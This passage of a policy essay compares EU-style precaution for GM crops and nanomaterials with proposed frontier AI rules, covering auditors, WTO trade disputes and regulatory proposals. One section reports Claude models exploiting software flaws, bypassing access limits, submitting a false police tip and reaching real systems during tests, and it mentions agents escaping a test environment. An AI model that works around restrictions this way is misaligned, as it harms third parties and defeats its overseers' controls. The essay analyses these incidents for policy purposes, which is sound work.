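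The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) describes Sacks as a venture capitalist with extensive AI investments who steered federal policy to the industry's benefit. Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026) reports that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval regime. Liability spares small firms the cost of approval, but a single large judgment could bankrupt them. It also compensates people only after they are harmed.

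Safety campaigners have also gained influence through policy staff. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about catastrophic AI risk and with close personal ties to Anthropic, was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Many of the fellows were probably sincere, like Yandle's Baptists, but a lawmaker who relies on them for technical advice should know who pays them.

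### Auditors under the White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed in September 2026, relies on outside auditors. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the deadlines that the companies have since accepted:

| Deadline | Commitment |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
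| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee |

The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the accord also doesn't specify who is qualified to be an auditor, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls to audit it, or agree on an audit that excludes the main risks. Desai's firm sells AI assessments and would probably benefit from stricter qualifications, but the accord does have these gaps.

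The best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors reported 7 percent of plants as exceeding the limit for particles in smoke, when 59 percent actually did. In an experiment with the state regulator, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some measurements. Later they also paid the auditors for accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80 percent, and the plants reduced their pollution.

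The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show that random assignment of auditors would be enough. Repeat measurements would also be harder for AI, because two competent evaluators can disagree about whether a model is dangerous. The choice of auditor therefore matters more, since a company can look for one it expects to judge its model favourably.

### Ways to limit capture

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it leaves open |
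| --- | --- | --- |
| Size exemption | Fixed costs that drive out small firms | Dangerous models from small firms |
| Publicly funded testing | Fixed costs and dependence on company data | Access to models, and pressure on the public budget |
| Assigned auditors | Auditors who want to please their client | Shortage of qualified auditors, and future jobs in the industry |
| Open data | Selective reporting | Results that could help attackers |

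American pesticide companies rarely pay to have a product approved for a minor crop, because they would sell too little of it. Since 1963, a publicly funded programme called IR-4 has produced the safety data for fruit, vegetables and other minor crops. A similar programme could have helped public breeders with GM plants. Britain's government-funded AI Security Institute already tests frontier models, but it depends on the companies to give it access before release.

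Ball proposes something between public testing and the accord. The government would license several private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over misuse by their customers. Ball expects competition between the certifiers to improve their methods and includes safeguards against certifiers competing by lowering their standards. The safeguards would have to be strong, because developers would have reason to seek the most lenient certifier. Assigning each developer a certifier would remove that incentive, but also much of the competition.

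The EU's register of food safety studies would be fairly easy to copy. An AI company would register each major safety evaluation before running it and later give the results to the regulator. The regulator would publish them, except for anything that could help someone build a weapon or break into a network. Outsiders could then see if a company had stopped reporting a test after its model began to fail it. A register would work less well for informal experiments, which researchers often change as they go.

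## Trade disputes and the spread of rules across borders

A rule that keeps a product out of a country also costs the foreign farmers and companies that sell it. American maize exports to the EU averaged about $300 million a year in the three years before the EU moratorium on GM crops. During the moratorium they fell to less than a tenth of that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agricultural Biotechnology* (2010). The EU had already approved one GM maize variety, but American farmers also grew varieties it had not approved, and exporters could not keep the harvests apart. In 2003 the United States took the dispute to the World Trade Organization (WTO).

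### What trade law asks of a precautionary rule

The WTO's Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (the SPS Agreement) covers national rules against risks such as pests, diseases and unsafe food. Each government chooses its own level of protection, but it must base its measures on a risk assessment and scientific evidence, so that it cannot disguise protection for its own farmers as a health measure. It must also complete its approval procedures "without undue delay".

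Article 5.7 makes room for precaution. Oliva and Zarrilli (2007), in *WTO Panel Report on the "EC–Biotech" Case*, list four conditions, all of which a government must meet:

1. The scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The government bases its measure on the information available.
3. It seeks the additional information needed for a more objective assessment.
4. It reviews the measure within a reasonable time.

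These resemble the conditions in the European Commission's 2000 guidelines on precaution. The main difference is that other governments can enforce them.

### EC–Biotech

The United States and Canada complained on 13 May 2003, and Argentina followed a day later. WTO (2006) summarises the panel's findings on their three targets:

| Target | Finding |
| --- | --- |
| A general moratorium on approvals | It existed from June 1999 to August 2003, although the EU denied it, and it caused undue delay |
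| The handling of 27 individual products | Undue delay for 24 of them |
| National bans on products the EU had already approved | Unlawful, because no risk assessment supported them |

The panel cared more about the reasons for a delay than its length. It did not find undue delay for a GM potato whose application had been pending for more than seven years. Governments may take the time they reasonably need to check that a product meets their requirements. But the panel did not accept waiting for better labelling rules as a justification, since those rules were not yet law and the EU could have attached similar conditions to each approval. It also rejected scientific uncertainty as a justification, because a government that lacks evidence can still reach a decision. The panel accepted a cautious approach within limits, and thought that an unlimited one would "swallow the discipline" on undue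 delay.

Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg imposed the bans. The EU's own scientific committees had assessed the products favourably, so its lawyers had to convince the panel that the committees' scientific judgement was inadequate, as Howse and Horn point out in *European Communities*. The panel reasoned that if scientists could complete a risk assessment, the evidence was sufficient, so Article 5.7 did not apply.

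This is the weakest part of the ruling, because scientists can complete an assessment and still have serious doubts. Oliva and Zarrilli worried that one country's assessment could stop every other country from taking provisional measures. In its 2008 ruling on hormone-treated beef, the WTO's Appellate Body was more flexible, holding that evidence that was once sufficient can become insufficient if new findings call it into question. Howse and Horn expected that decision to make the panel's statements on precaution less important.

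### Did the ruling outlaw precaution?

The WTO panel's ruling in EC–Biotech was much narrower than the ban on the precautionary principle it is sometimes described as. ASIL's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report* notes that the panel ruled neither on whether GM organisms are safe in general nor on whether the EU's approval procedure is lawful. The complainants had challenged only the EU's failure to use the procedure, not the procedure itself.

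The EU also argued that precaution had become a general principle of international law. The WTO panel called the principle's legal status "unsettled" and declined to take a position. It quoted an earlier Appellate Body ruling that the principle "finds reflection in Article 5.7" but does not override the rest of the agreement. The EU's argument based on the Cartagena Protocol, the treaty on trade in living GM organisms, failed because the panel thought it did not have to consider a treaty unless it bound every WTO member.

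Telos' *GMO's, WTO and the EU*, written after the parties received the preliminary conclusions, was already correcting the misunderstanding that the EU had to approve GM crops. The EU only had to finish its approval procedures, and a refusal based on a proper risk assessment would have been a different case. Howse and Horn add that a measure with aims other than health or the environment might be lawful under other WTO agreements, which do not require a scientific basis. Governments that disliked GM crops for economic or ethical reasons therefore chose the hardest justification to defend when they presented their bans as safety measures.

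### What changed in practice

The ruling changed very little. The EU had resumed approvals in 2004, two years before the ruling. In December 2010 the EU counted 34 authorisations since the panel's creation, while the United States complained that there had been none since August (WTO, 2010). Nearly all of the 34 authorisations were for import rather than planting. The backlog of applications had grown from 40 products to 70 in a year, according to the American biotechnology industry's trade group, BIO (2009).

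The national bans were even harder to remove. In December 2006, four weeks after the WTO adopted the ruling, only four of the 25 member states supported the Commission's proposal to make Austria lift its bans on two GM maize varieties.

The complainants won the legal case, but the trade panel could not make European governments want GM crops. Canada settled in 2009 and Argentina in 2010, both in return for meetings with the Commission twice a year. In January 2008 the United States asked for permission to retaliate, but a month later it agreed with the EU to suspend the arbitration. *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, the US trade representative's page on the case, still lists it as "Pending".

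### How a trace stops a ship

The settlements with Canada and Argentina also provided for talks on asynchronous approval, where a crop is legal in the exporting country but not yet in the importing one. If the importer tolerates no trace of an unapproved crop, planting even a small area of it can disrupt trade in the whole harvest.

A ship carrying 60,000 tonnes of maize holds the crop of about 6,000 hectares. If six-tenths of a hectare was planted with an unapproved variety, about one kernel in 10,000 will be unapproved. An inspector who tests 3,000 kernels has a 26 percent chance of finding at least one unapproved kernel. If an exporter sends ten such ships, there is a 95 percent chance that an inspector will stop at least one, and the exporter cannot tell in advance which.

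A shipment can be rejected over traces of a different crop. In 2009 European ports turned away American soybeans because the cargoes contained dust from unapproved GM maize. This also hurt European feed makers, who depend on imports. COCERAL, the association of European feedstuffs traders, warned that Argentina and Brazil could not guarantee shipments free of such traces either. In 2011 the EU began to tolerate up to 0.1 percent of some unapproved GM crops in animal feed, but not in food.

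StarLink maize caused the first big trade disruption of this kind. American regulators had approved this insect-resistant variety in 1998 for animal feed but not for people, because its Bt protein broke down slowly in digestion tests, which suggested it might be an allergen. Farmers planted it on less than 1 percent of the country's maize area. In September 2000 campaigners reported finding it in taco shells, and companies recalled about 300 products. Japan and South Korea, both major customers, cut their purchases after finding traces. The economists Colin Carter and Aaron Smith later estimated that the contamination lowered American maize prices by 6.8 percent for at least a year. Government scientists tested people who had reported allergic reactions and found no sign that StarLink had caused them.

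In 2006, traces of LibertyLink rice 601, a herbicide-tolerant variety that no country had approved, turned up in American long-grain rice. Bayer had acquired the variety, whose field trials ended in 2001. Japan stopped buying American long-grain rice, and the EU demanded a test for every shipment. The US government approved the variety three months after announcing the discovery, partly because it had already cleared similar ones, but the approval did not reopen the foreign markets. In 2011 Bayer agreed to pay rice farmers up to $750 million.

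The two cases differ in how much the rules were to blame. Regulators had a specific reason to keep StarLink out of food, and the mistake was to assume that farmers and grain elevators could keep feed and food apart. With the rice, nearly all the damage came from the legal status of trace amounts that nobody had good reason to fear.

Syngenta sold a new GM maize to American farmers before China had approved it, and in late 2013 China began rejecting cargoes that contained it. Syngenta later settled the farmers' lawsuits for about $1.5 billion. Since then, seed companies have had a strong reason to hold back a new variety until every major importing country accepts it. The slowest large importer can therefore delay planting in a country whose own regulators have no objection.

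### Rules for poorer countries

The Cartagena Protocol gave many governments their first rules on GM organisms. It allows an importing country to refuse a GM organism when scientific knowledge of its effects is incomplete. The UN Environment Programme helped more than 100 countries draft laws to apply the protocol. By early 2007 it had 135 ratifications, but the three countries that brought the WTO case had not ratified it. Several African governments based strict import rules on the protocol. Oliva and Zarrilli warn that these rules may be vulnerable to challenge at the WTO, where the panel gave the protocol almost no weight.

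Fear of losing European customers pushed in the same direction. A country that exports food to Europe may decide that growing any GM crop is not worth the risk to its reputation. The political scientist Robert Paarlberg calculated in 2006 that African countries had few exports at risk, but a government does not need much evidence to act on its exporters' complaints.

Zambia is the best-known case. In 2002, when drought had left more than two million Zambians short of food, President Levy Mwanawasa refused American food aid because it contained GM maize. Several neighbouring countries accepted such maize once it had been milled, which prevents farmers from planting it. Zambia refused even that, after a delegation of its scientists visited the United States, Europe and South Africa and advised caution. There are several explanations:

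- Exports. Zambia sold vegetables to Europe and feared that GM maize would spread to its fields. The United States told the WTO panel that the EU's moratorium had contributed to restrictions in some developing countries.
- Health. Many Zambians eat maize at nearly every meal, and many were malnourished or had HIV. The government doubted that safety evidence from well-fed Americans applied to them.
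- Distrust. The United States gave its own surplus grain instead of money to buy African maize, and critics suspected that it wanted to open a market for GM seed. Paarlberg puts more weight on the influence of European governments and campaign groups.

Zambia's refusal of milled maize, which cannot pollinate crops, suggests that protecting exports was not its only reason. Worries about health and distrust of the donor probably mattered at least as much. Aid agencies found other grain for Zambia, and there seems to be no reliable count of how many people went hungry because of the decision.

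### Mexico's maize

Mexico is the largest buyer of American maize, importing about $5 billion worth a year. In February 2023 it banned GM maize in dough and tortillas and ordered a gradual end to its use in other food and in feed. The United States challenged the decree under the North American trade agreement, the USMCA, whose chapter on health measures closely follows the SPS Agreement.

Mexico argued that its people eat far more maize than Americans do, often as minimally processed flour, and that GM varieties threaten the native maize its farmers have bred for thousands of years. On 20 December 2024 the panel ruled for the United States on all seven claims. It accepted Mexico's concerns as legitimate but found that Mexico had not based its measures on a proper risk assessment. The argument about diet was a reasonable hypothesis that Mexico could have tested.

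In February 2025 Mexico withdrew the restrictions. The next month it amended its constitution to ban the planting of GM maize. Imports continue, so American grain farmers lose little from the ban. But imported kernels that people spill or sow could carry engineered genes to native maize. As in Europe, trade pressure worked much better against import barriers than against a refusal to grow the crop.

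### Why nanomaterials caused less trouble

No government seems to have taken another to a WTO panel over a nanomaterial. One reason is that the EU mostly lets companies sell these products unless a regulator objects, so exporters rarely face a closed market. Regulators in Europe and the United States also developed many of their test methods together at the OECD, and large manufacturers in both places faced similar questions.

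Products containing nanomaterials are easier to keep separate than GM crops. A factory controls what goes into a sunscreen or a paint, and the particles do not spread to another factory's products the way pollen spreads between fields. When the EU banned titanium dioxide in food, a sweet maker could change its recipe for Europe and keep the old one elsewhere. A maize exporter cannot separate its grain by market in this way, because the grain passes through shared trucks, silos and ships.

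### American objections to Europe's digital rules

Frontier AI has already entered trade politics, mostly through disputes over other technology laws. In July 2026, members of Congress urged President Trump to investigate the EU's Digital Markets Act, which limits the power of large online platforms, and its Digital Services Act, which covers harmful content. *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they wanted him to use Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US government impose tariffs in response to foreign practices it considers unfair.

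Two days later the European Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. Trump then announced a Section 301 investigation, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026). A trade consultant expects the damage to fall largely on European exporters that have nothing to do with technology, according to *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？* (冯, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai. In November the United States proposed action against 14 economies under the same law, but over excess manufacturing capacity, not digital rules (USTR, 2026).

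The American government has also objected to the EU's AI rules. In April 2025 its mission in Brussels wrote to the Commission to oppose the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The Commission published the code anyway, but in November 2025 it proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems such as hiring software. American pressure may have contributed, but European companies had also asked for a delay, and the technical standards were late.

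A repeat of EC–Biotech over AI is unlikely. The SPS Agreement covers food, animals and plants, while the WTO agreements that might apply to software do not require a scientific risk assessment. The Appellate Body has lacked the members to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments. A government that loses before a panel can therefore often prevent a final ruling by appealing. Tariff threats are quicker, and the government making them does not have to prove that the other side's rule is unscientific.

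### Models that arrive late or not at all

American companies have sometimes kept AI products out of Europe for a while:

| Product | Release elsewhere | Release in the EU | Main issue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google's Bard chatbot | May 2023, in about 180 countries | July 2023 | Questions from the Irish privacy regulator |
| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone | October 2024, in the United States | April 2025 | Digital Markets Act |
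| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that can read images | September 2024 | Licence excludes EU developers | Uncertainty about EU rules, especially on training data |

None of these cases depended on the AI Act's duties for the most powerful models, which did not apply until August 2025. Two of the waits lasted only months, compared with decades for some GM crops. Companies also have a motive to blame regulation, since customers annoyed by a missing feature put pressure on lawmakers. Still, Europeans lose something when a product is late, and a stricter approval rule could make the waits longer.

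Blocking a model is much harder than delaying one. Italy's privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data in January 2025, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model under a licence that lets anyone copy, change and sell them. Italian programmers could still download R1 from an American website and run it on their own computers, without sending data to China. The AI Act applies to foreign providers that offer models in the EU, but a fine has little effect on a company with no staff or assets there, and withdrawing a model does not delete the copies people have already downloaded.

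### What carries over to a download

| Border effect | GM crops | AI models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stopping imports | Inspectors can hold a ship | Authorities can block an app or online service, but hardly a file |
| Traces | A few kernels can stop a cargo | An exact copy is easy to identify, but a model distilled from a banned one may not be |
| Spread of the importer's rules | Seed companies wait for large buyers | Developers may test every model to the strictest standard, but can limit some features country by country |
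| Retaliation | The United States asked for it, then suspended its request | The United States has threatened tariffs on unrelated goods |

The spread of rules probably matters most for safety. A company trains a frontier model once and sells it everywhere, so if the EU requires a test before release, users in other countries also benefit from the result. Rules on how people use a model are less likely to spread, because the company can switch off a feature in one country and leave it on in another. A developer that does not need European customers can ignore both kinds of rule.

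Britain is trying to close that gap by agreement. In September 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham presented the country as an honest broker for a global deal, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out the proposed "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to conclude during its 2027 presidency of the G20. It has four guardrails:

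- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion. The government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This order makes sense for a country that mostly uses models from abroad, but it delays British law until other governments agree.

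*How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that the Compact needs the United States and China to take part. The Cartagena Protocol could work without the largest exporters of GM crops because each importing country could enforce it at its own ports. An importing country has no comparable control over a model that anyone can download, so the Compact will do little about the most dangerous models unless the countries that train them take part. G20 declarations are not legally binding, and the group works by consensus, so both the United States and China have reason to expect a text weak enough to sign.

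## How far the comparison with frontier AI holds

The history of GM crops and nanomaterials is a guide to AI policy only where frontier AI resembles them. The differences do not all favour the same side:

| Feature | GM crops and nanomaterials | Frontier AI | Effect on the case for precaution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pace | Products stay the same for years | Models improve within months | Stronger for acting early, weaker for detailed fixed rules |
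| Worst case | Mostly local or gradual | Possibly global and permanent | Stronger |
| Observed hazard | Mostly laboratory results at first | Unintended actions on real computer systems | Somewhat stronger |
| Reversibility | Genes can spread, but companies can withdraw most products | Companies can switch off a hosted model but cannot recall published weights | Stronger for published weights, weaker for hosted models |
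| Developers | A few seed companies, many nanomaterial makers | A few companies that need scarce chips | Stronger, because rules are easier to enforce |
| Competition | Mostly commercial | Commercial and military | Weaker for acting alone, stronger for acting together |
| Benefits | Small for European shoppers | Potentially enormous | Weaker |

### A faster technology

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI model can work out how unfamiliar environments behave. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent on the standard one. A single benchmark can exaggerate the pace of progress, since companies work hard on tests that attract attention. Still, GM regulators never faced a technology that changed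 nearly this fast, and the MON810 maize grown in Spain carries the same inserted gene as it did in 1998.

The speed of frontier AI development strengthens the case for acting before harm appears. If a government needs two years to respond, a harm that doubles every four months grows 64-fold in that time, while one that doubles every two years grows only twofold. But this speed also strengthens the case against writing particular tests into law.

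However, society does not change as fast as AI models improve. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) regard AI as transformative but expect people and organisations to set the pace of its effects. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Two of them had earlier compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

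If they are right, governments have more time to deal with harms that depend on widespread adoption. A short delay would also sacrifice fewer benefits, because hospitals, for instance, would need years to make full use of a new model anyway. But slow institutions give little protection against a criminal who needs nobody's approval, or against a model that causes damage while its developer is still testing it.

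### Unintended actions on real websites

Damage during testing has already happened on a small scale. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of action by its Claude models:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites
- getting around a fee or an access token to reach data
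- using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic calls most of these behaviours "persistence", which means a model that cannot complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping.

The best-known case began on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on random web pages. It reached a site where the public can send Philadelphia police information about unsolved murders, and submitted a false tip as if it might know something about a case. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and never reached the centre that vets tips. Anthropic discovered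 it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, and the police called the delay unacceptable.

Anthropic concluded that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". This seems fair for the murder tip, but the company was judging its own product and withheld many details of the other cases, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in the affected systems. Anthropic has turned off internet access for all internal tests until it can show that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

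The company considers these cases much less severe than the four in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were taking security tests and had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. One of these incidents happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as severe.

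All this is fairly weak evidence about catastrophic risk. A model that files a false tip to finish a task may have no harmful aim beyond the task. In a risk report on a more powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described a similar willingness to misbehave in order to complete tasks, but did not believe the model had dangerous coherent goals.

How much the incidents should change anyone's mind depends on how likely they would be if advanced AI were controllable. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is uncontrollable, and that such incidents would be certain if so. Seeing them should raise that estimate to only about 12 percent if they would be 80 percent likely with controllable AI, but to about 36 percent if they would be 20 percent likely. The 80 percent figure seems closer to the truth, since any developer that gives agents hard tasks and internet access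 should expect some clumsy mistakes.

The incidents are better evidence about developers' controls. A company that takes safety seriously accidentally connected its test models to the internet and took ten weeks to notice a false murder tip. That failure and the escape of OpenAI's agents from their test environment in July both weaken any safety case that relies on outside controls to stop a dangerous model.

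When the EU halted GM approvals, its governments were worried mainly about possible harms and a few laboratory results. Regulators of frontier AI start with more direct evidence of harm, though the harm is minor. Models tend to misbehave when they meet an obstacle, which suggests a narrow remedy. Developers can create such obstacles in a sealed environment and check whether the model stops.

### A larger worst case and larger benefits

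Critics also made a ruin argument against GM crops, but it depended on a mechanism for global spread that most crop scientists rejected. AI researchers are more divided. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, cite a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers in which over a third thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The survey records opinions and doesn't measure the risk itself, but there seems to be no similar survey result for GM crops.

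Nanotechnology shows the risk of relying on speculative fears. Around 2000 some people worried about "grey goo", in which self-replicating machines would turn everything on Earth into copies of themselves. Nobody had built such a machine. Eric Drexler had described the danger in the 1980s, but in 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that useful nanotechnology would not need self-replicating machines. Loss of control over AI is also speculative, but existing AI products are much closer to the feared systems than nanotechnology products were to grey goo, because companies are deliberately building AI that acts on its own and helps to develop its successors.

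The benefits of AI may be larger too, which raises the break-even probability *B* / (*B* + *H*). If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion and a permanent ban would forgo benefits of $10 billion, as for a valuable crop, a 0.01 percent chance of catastrophe justifies the ban. If the benefits are $10 trillion, the chance must be about 9 percent. The threshold is lower for anyone who thinks human extinction would be far worse than a loss of $100 trillion. A temporary delay needs much less justification than a ban, because it gives up only a small part of the benefits.

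### Copies, chips and competitors

A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off for everyone within minutes, which no seed company can do with a crop. But if the company publishes the weights, or a thief copies them, nobody can get all the copies back. Precaution therefore matters most just before publication, and security matters as soon as a dangerous model exists. A published model loses commercial value as newer ones appear, but any instructions it could give for making a pathogen would remain just as dangerous.

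Few companies can train a frontier model, which makes regulation easier. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips three months, which is hard to hide. An inspector could check a few dozen large data centres much more easily than every field of maize.

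This advantage applies only to large training runs. A run the size of DeepSeek-V3's would need only about 2,000 such chips for seven weeks, and running a finished model takes far fewer. As algorithms improve, more developers will be able to match today's frontier without attracting attention. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and so put more weight on making society resilient.

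Competition mainly affects who should be cautious. Europe's refusal to plant GM maize did not make American maize any more dangerous to Europeans, but a country or company that is careful with AI can still suffer from a rival's accident. Voluntary promises are especially vulnerable to competition. Like the White House Accord, the assurances that American companies gave the Biden administration in 2023 were voluntary. They largely disappeared, especially after DeepSeek's success in early 2025, according to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website.

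### Opposite lessons from the same history

*Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Castro and McLaughlin, 2019) uses GM bans as a warning against precautionary AI regulation. Its publisher, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, is a think tank that receives money from technology companies. Castro and McLaughlin argue that most innovations bring large benefits and modest, reversible risks, so governments should encourage them and correct specific problems as they appear. They cite research suggesting that GM crops could have saved thousands of lives in African countries that delayed approval, although such estimates are very uncertain.

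Castro and McLaughlin's advice suits most of the policies they criticise, which include proposed bans on self-driving cars and San Francisco's restrictions on delivery robots. If a delivery robot keeps blocking a pavement, the city can see the problem and remove the robot. But they accept precaution for nuclear power, because mistakes could be catastrophic. Their disagreement with supporters of frontier AI regulation is therefore mostly about whether AI belongs in the same category as nuclear power. In 2019 they thought it clearly did not, and quoted an executive who compared the chance of a scientist building a hostile superintelligence to that of accidentally building a space station from Lego. That confidence is harder to hold now that AI agents have broken into real companies' systems.

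Bronwyn Howell makes a more technical objection in *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. She argues that precautionary risk management was designed for older AI systems that analyse large data sets and does not suit large language models. She would regulate specific applications instead. She is right that an assessor cannot list every use of a general-purpose model in advance, whereas a toxicologist can list the ways people eat maize. But regulating by application, like any approach triggered by use, misses theft and loss of control.

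In The Conversation, Maynard and Dudley praise the nanotechnology field for consulting early and widely. After the backlash against GM crops, American officials brought together researchers, companies, teachers and campaigners, and a 2003 law made broad participation part of the national research programme. Maynard and Dudley contrast this with AI policy, where the White House and the Senate had mostly listened to company executives and technical experts.

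Maynard helped lead the nanotechnology work, so he is partly praising his own efforts. Consultation may have helped prevent a backlash, but shoppers also hardly noticed the new materials. Consultation did not produce safety data, because companies largely ignored the voluntary reporting schemes. Broad consultation still seems worth copying for AI, because people outside the industry can judge which risks they are willing to accept. But regulators would also need the power to demand evidence.

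Druzin and colleagues argue that precaution is a general principle of international law and that, together with the right to life, it obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. The first claim is doubtful, since the WTO's panel on GM crops called the principle's legal status unsettled. Even if states do have this duty, it does not determine which policies they must adopt. One government could try to fulfil it by funding research and another by banning large training runs.

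### Two cases are a poor sample

GM crops and nanomaterials attract attention partly because people still disagree about whether precaution was worthwhile in those cases. Suppose precaution clearly succeeded for 50 out of 100 technologies, clearly failed for 20 and remains disputed for 30. Someone could study all 30 disputed cases without learning that the clear successes outnumbered the clear failures.

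Asbestos would leave a very different impression from GM crops and nanomaterials. A British factory inspector warned about its dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last commonly used type until 1999, and over 2,000 people a year there still die of mesothelioma. In 2001 David Gee and Morris Greenberg, writing for the European Environment Agency, cited an estimate that a Dutch ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared about 34,000 victims and saved €19 billion. In 1965 the link with mesothelioma was plausible but unproven.

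That example comes from a collection with the opposite bias, because its editors were looking for warnings that governments had ignored. *Lessons from the Past for Regulating AI* (2024), a working paper from George Washington University, uses commercial flight, biotechnology and the internet as its cases. Aviation supports the case for strict safety rules, while Castro and McLaughlin credit light rules for the internet's success in America. The choice of cases can therefore largely determine the conclusion.

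Two cases can still show how a particular rule goes wrong. One compulsory rat study shows that a test can remain required after the reason for it has gone, and one voting system shows that a decision can stall for twenty years. But two cases are too few to show how often precaution does more good than harm. A larger sample would not settle that question for the worst AI risks either, because it could not include a technology that had wiped out humanity.

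## Precautionary rules proposed for frontier AI, tested against the record

Anyone drafting a precautionary rule for frontier AI can check it for the weaknesses that appeared in the regulation of GM crops and nanomaterials. Seven questions cover most of them:

1. Does the trigger track danger? EU law required approval for a CRISPR mutation but not for the identical mutation made with radiation.
2. Can developers produce the required proof? Many nanomaterial companies had no suitable tests.
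3. Must someone decide by a date? Twenty years after Pioneer applied, European farmers still could not plant its 1507 maize.
4. Does waiting produce knowledge? Britain's field trials showed which GM crops harmed wildlife, while the EU moratorium tested nothing.
5. Who bears the cost? Approval costs drove out public breeders and minor crops more than multinationals.
6. Who checks the checker? Auditors whom Indian factories chose and paid missed most of the pollution violations.
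7. What happens at the border? Traces of an unapproved rice cost American farmers export sales, but no inspector can stop a downloaded model.

The main proposals for frontier AI fall into five groups, which fill the four slots of a precautionary rule very differently:

| Rule | Harm | Evidence | Remedy | Burden of proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibition | Loss of control or extinction through superintelligence | A serious possibility | No development | On whoever wants to build it |
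| Government approval | In Amodei's version, "an unacceptable risk to the public" | Test results, as officials judge them | No release, or no training | On the developer under a licence, on the government under a power to block |
| Capability thresholds | Catastrophes such as a biological attack | A dangerous ability, or failure to rule one out | Stated safeguards | On the developer, which usually also judges the evidence |
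| Caution graded by reversibility | Harm from risky, autonomous or hard-to-reverse uses | Depends on the use | Stronger testing, oversight and safeguards | Mostly open |
| Disclosure and audit | Catastrophic risk, as the law defines it | None needed | Publication, incident reports and audits | On the developer to inform, on everyone else to react |

### A prohibition until scientists and the public agree

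The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, launched the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. The signatories want to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in" (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Over 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter 65*).

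Supporters disagree about what they signed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, describes it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. Both readings have the same effect for now, because nobody can supply the proof that would lift the prohibition.

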